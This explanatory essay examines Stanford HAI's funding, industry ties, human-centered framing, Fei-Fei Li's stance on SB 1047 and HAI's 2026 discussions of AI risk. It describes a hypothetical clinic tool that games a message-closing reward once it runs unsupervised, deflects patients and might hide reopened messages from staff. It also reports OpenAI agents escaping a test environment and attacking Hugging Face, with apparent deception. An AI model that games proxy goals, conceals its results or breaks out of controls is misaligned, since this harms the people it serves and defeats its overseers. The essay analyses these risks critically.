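Many of the companies involved buy AI or advise others on using it rather than building the largest models. HAI's 2025 report names Accenture, IBM and the venture capital firm Felicis as members, and mentions three more that joined through the Stanford AI Lab. In earlier announcements, HAI welcomed the bank Wells Fargo, the insurer AXA, the accounting firm PwC and the consulting firm McKinsey, though some may have since left. These companies have less to lose from rules on AI developers than Google does, but they have an interest in research that makes AI easier to adopt.

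### The council in 2026 and HAI's critical research

The merger of May 2026 did not reduce the council leadership's ties to the industry. Hennessy, its new co-chair, is the chairman of Alphabet, according to Stanford HAI's undated profile *John Hennessy*. As a former Stanford president, he has his own reasons to want HAI to succeed. But he now helps raise money for an institute whose researchers evaluate AI models, while chairing the parent company of a leading AI developer. Li, the other co-chair, founded the AI company World Labs. Staff have also moved between HAI and the industry. Sellitto, who had defended the 2019 speaker list, left in 2022 to become head of geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic.

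Even so, HAI's researchers have continued to do work that technology companies might not welcome. At its 2021 fall conference, HAI examined proposals for outside audits of AI and for "middleware", software that would let users choose someone other than the platform to filter their social media feeds. Percy Liang, who directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models, used Microsoft's cloud credits to study whether large AI models produce the same outcomes, and so the same harms, wherever organizations use them. His center also publishes an index that rates AI developers on their transparency. HAI's accounts don't list who funds those ratings or how much each donor gives.

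## Does a "human-centered" approach avoid the hardest safety questions?

HAI wants AI that benefits people and adds to what they can do. The safety objection is that this aim doesn't provide a way to keep a very capable system under control. Engineers can sincerely want a system to serve people and still build one that does something else. "Augment, not replace" has a similar gap, because it describes a good result but not how to achieve it. In a Chinese interview transcript, 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), Li said people should stop talking about AI "replacing" humans and think of it as enhancing them. She described this as at least what she hoped AI would be, and the companies that build and buy AI don't have to share that hope.

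Hardly anyone seems to have published this objection against HAI or Etchemendy. The closest named critics attacked Li's opposition to a California safety bill in 2024, but they were arguing about the bill, not human-centered AI. The objection is more often made against any approach that starts from human benefit.

### A helpful tool with the wrong goal

Suppose a clinic installs an AI tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, and nurses read each draft before sending it. The developers trained the tool by rewarding it whenever someone closed a message. In trials, the nurses work twice as fast, the patients get clear answers, and everybody likes the tool. It passes every usability test and clearly augments the nurses.

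The clinic then lets the tool run the inbox by itself. While a nurse was checking, the tool could get a message closed only by writing a good reply. Now it can close messages itself, and it closes far more of them by telling patients to call another department. The managers see fewer open messages and think the tool is doing even better. It had learned to get messages closed rather than to get patients helped, and nobody could see the difference until it had more freedom. If the staff start reopening messages, a more capable system might also learn to hide those messages from them.

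The trials were honest, but the developers tested whether nurses work better with the tool, while the clinic needed to know how the tool would behave without nurses. In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), HAI researchers Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues urge policymakers to check for this kind of mismatch by asking what someone is claiming, what they actually tested, and whether the two match.

A defender of HAI could reply that the clinic's mistake was removing the nurse, which goes against "augment, not replace." That's right, and keeping a person in charge of each decision is a real safety measure. But the clinic saves money by removing her, and HAI can't stop it. The measure also becomes less effective as AI systems do more work than anyone has time to check.

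In a much more serious case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Pinney (2026) in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*.

### What Etchemendy has said about AI risk

In the 2019 essay on independence that Stanford HAI published, Etchemendy wrote that officials, journalists and business leaders need to understand AI well enough to "distinguish genuine risks from the fears of science fiction". Someone who worries about losing control of AI may suspect that he meant to dismiss that concern, but he gave no examples of either category. He also named safety among the critical issues HAI would study, along with bias, privacy, ethics, transparency and work. That doesn't settle whether he took loss of control seriously, because "safety" can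 mean making sure a car brakes in time as well as keeping a system from resisting being switched off.

He and Li also wrote a short article for TIME, *No, Today's AI Isn't Sentient. Here's How We Know* (2024), in response to people who think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are sentient (able to have subjective experiences) because the models generate reports of such experiences. When a person says "I'm hungry", they argued, we believe it largely because the person has a body that needs food. A language model produces the same words because they are the most likely continuation of its text. It has no stomach or toes, so it can't feel hunger or toe pain. They concluded that today's models have no feelings and that larger language models won't have them either.

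This is a strong argument against treating the output "I'm hungry" as evidence that a model is hungry. It is weaker as proof that no language model could have any experiences, because it assumes that every experience depends on a body, which people who believe in sentient AI would dispute.

In their passage on extinction, Li and Etchemendy wrote that the most prominent position in the debate was that "sentient AI" could endanger humanity, since it might develop desires that clash with ours. But the fear of losing control doesn't depend on sentience. The clinic's tool caused trouble without being sentient. VanRullen argues in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) that people who think a conscious AI must be an existential threat are confusing consciousness with intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it soon,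 write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, that such a system "won't necessarily be sentient".

The TIME article therefore doesn't address the problem of control, though some readers may have thought it resolved the problem. This doesn't mean Etchemendy considers the problem imaginary. He and Li said that their piece wasn't comprehensive and that they were mainly disputing the argument based on what chatbots report. He doesn't say in the essay or the article how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, or whether a system without feelings could escape human control. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, summarized its joint interview with him and Li as explaining why society should "cautiously" embrace AI, which is compatible with almost any view of the risk.

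Li has said more, though her views are not evidence of Etchemendy's. In November 2023 she told Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review that she respected the debate about existential risk but was less convinced of the danger than Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (*AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*). On the radio program Science Friday, she named disinformation, job changes, bias and loss of privacy as more urgent. In February 2025, according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*, she called for policy based on "science, not science fiction", a phrase much like Etchemendy's.

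### Present harms and catastrophic ones

Some scholars would agree with Li's priorities. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote that prioritizing a speculative risk of annihilation distracts from protecting vulnerable people now. He also thought that talk of existential threats raises the status of the people closest to AI. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2024) argued that existential risk diverts attention because it grabs headlines. In September, Lennard (2026) made a similar complaint in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointing to data centers and military AI. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch gave a financial example, OpenAI's grants since 2023 for work on the safety of superhuman AI.

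These critics have a point when money or attention is limited. A researcher funded to study superintelligence has less time to study biased hiring software. But a lot of work addresses both present harms and loss of control. An outside inspector with access to a company's models could check them for bias and for attempts to evade control. The AI researchers who warned in Noema that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators also thought work on present problems would help against existential risks. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to assign to either category, since it was a present harm that came from a loss of control.

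Whether HAI's framing looks sensible or evasive depends largely on where one thinks an AI system's goals come from. Li's interview with Issues in Science and Technology is titled "AI is a tool, and its values are human values." If that is true, the important questions are who uses the tool, on whom and under what rules, and HAI's lawyers, economists and doctors are the right people to study them. But if a capable system can acquire goals that nobody chose, as the clinic's tool did, someone also has to make sure it does what *any* human wants, and most of HAI's disciplines offer little help with that.

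Dealing with bias first is reasonable for people who expect such systems in thirty years, but those who expect them next year will think HAI is wasting the time that's left.

### Li and SB 1047

The disagreement became practical in 2024, over California's bill SB 1047. The bill would have required companies to run safety tests on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to limit any risks they found, according to Fortune (2024). Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had in mind dangers such as an attack on the electric grid or a chemical weapon, and told the public broadcaster KQED, "It's not science fiction at all."

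Li (2024) objected in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that California's AI bill would make developers liable for misuse they couldn't foresee. She said a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might shut down, and she thought academic research would suffer for the same reason. She also complained that the bill didn't address bias or deepfakes.

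Yoshua Bengio (2024), another pioneer of deep learning, replied nine days later that developers would only need to be able to shut down models under their control. A student who had downloaded a copy would keep it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also described amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Li seems to have been wrong about this, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called her claim false. She also overstated her point about liability, since Transformer noted that companies could be liable if they had failed to take "reasonable care". She was right that the bill left out bias and deepfakes, but a law against one danger doesn't have to cover the others.

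Critics also questioned Li's motives. Journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian that she had repeated misleading talking points from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz without disclosing that it backed her startup, World Labs. Her byline in Fortune didn't mention World Labs. Readers should have known about the investment, though it doesn't refute her arguments. Bengio's article did disclose that Wiener's office had helped arrange it.

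Li's allies against the bill included Nancy Pelosi and eight members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto it, as Fortune (2024) reported that August. Newsom vetoed the bill in September and proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop new guardrails.

Li signed her article alone and didn't mention HAI in it, so it is not evidence of what Etchemendy or the institute thought. But she was HAI's co-director, and the Carnegie Endowment called her that when it cited her opposition, so readers could easily have taken her position for HAI's.

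### HAI's policy work and research

The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Li co-led, was more favorable to regulation than her article. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and it supported outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and an incident-reporting system. According to Stanford HAI, Rob Reich and UC Berkeley's Deirdre Mulligan advised the state's technology department in September 2026 on carrying out the transparency rules in SB-53, the law that followed the report.

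Newsom went further that month with an executive order to set up independent oversight of AI companies and advance an emergency "kill switch" for the most powerful models. Pinney reported that Reich is one of the four experts advising on it, so an HAI associate director was helping the state work out how to create a kill switch two years after Li attacked one. Reich told the newspaper that an escape-proof testing environment would be only a "band-aid" and that better methods of measuring AI were more important.

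HAI's research record is more mixed. Researchers at its Center for Research on Foundation Models score AI models on safety datasets, which are typically collections of prompts with rules for marking the answers. These tests can show whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, but they reveal much less about how an agent will behave when it works unsupervised for days. Stanford researchers have also found that the standard tests of safety, bias and reasoning often don't measure what their makers claim, and HAI publicized the finding in September 2026.

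In 2024, Percy Liang, Daniel Ho and three other Stanford scholars advised the US AI Safety Institute on how to manage the misuse of powerful models, according to Stanford HAI. This is serious safety work, but it addresses people who direct a system toward harm rather than systems that nobody can direct. Some of HAI's older research comes closer to the problem of control. At the 2019 launch, the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh said that safe interaction starts with systems that better model people's preferences, as The Gradient reported. Stanford's Center for AI Safety specializes in the subject, but its work isn't evidence of what HAI chose to fund.

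HAI's largest grants suggest it has other priorities. In November 2026 it awarded $3.5 million to seven teams for projects in medicine, science, law and education, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*. Some of those projects may involve safety, but HAI's summary of the awards didn't mention control of advanced AI.

### The events of 2026

Stanford HAI promises in its values statement that it "maintains neutrality" and does no advocacy, though it encourages individual researchers to defend particular policies. HAI is therefore unlikely to call for a pause in AI development, but it can still host debates about AI risks and fund research on control. It also isn't neutral about everything, since in the same statement it favors AI that augments people.

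HAI took up the question of control in September 2026, when its executive director, Russell Wald, asked three Stanford scholars about the Hugging Face attack and whether AI can be slowed down. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to satisfy an objective, but the scale of the agents' coordination stood out to her. The physicist Surya Ganguli said that interacting models could develop properties that single models lack, and that the science of such groups was only beginning. Reich was more worried by the agents' apparent deception. "I think we have genuine cause for concern," he said. In its introduction to the discussion, HAI described such questions as "once largely confined to research labs and science fiction".

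The fall conference on 28 October, which Li and Landay chaired, was closer to HAI's traditional concerns. In Stanford HAI's *Confronting Our AI Future* (2026), the organizers wrote about students' and workers' fears for their future and called for tools that "augment, rather than replace" people's purpose, creativity and independence.

On 9 November, HAI hosted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction. About 200 people came (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). Coxon wanted governments to limit companies to using 5 percent of AI computing power for training new models, with an international agency monitoring the chips. This would leave more time for research on making AI follow human values.

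Reich, who led the conversation, asked whether the world was close to an intelligence explosion, and Coxon predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would become better at strategy and persuasion. When Coxon called political activism "kind of cringe", Reich asked if a "benevolent technocrat" would be preferable, and Coxon said yes, ideally. Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, asked about unemployment, a more immediate harm, and whether companies could measure how much of it a model would cause before they released the model. Coxon said this was hard and recommended releasing models gradually.

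Coxon also accused the leading AI companies of paying "lip service" to a slowdown to keep employees from leaving. A week later, HAI had scheduled a talk by Christopher Ong on how OpenAI's models could speed up AI research, according to Stanford HAI's *Upcoming Events*.
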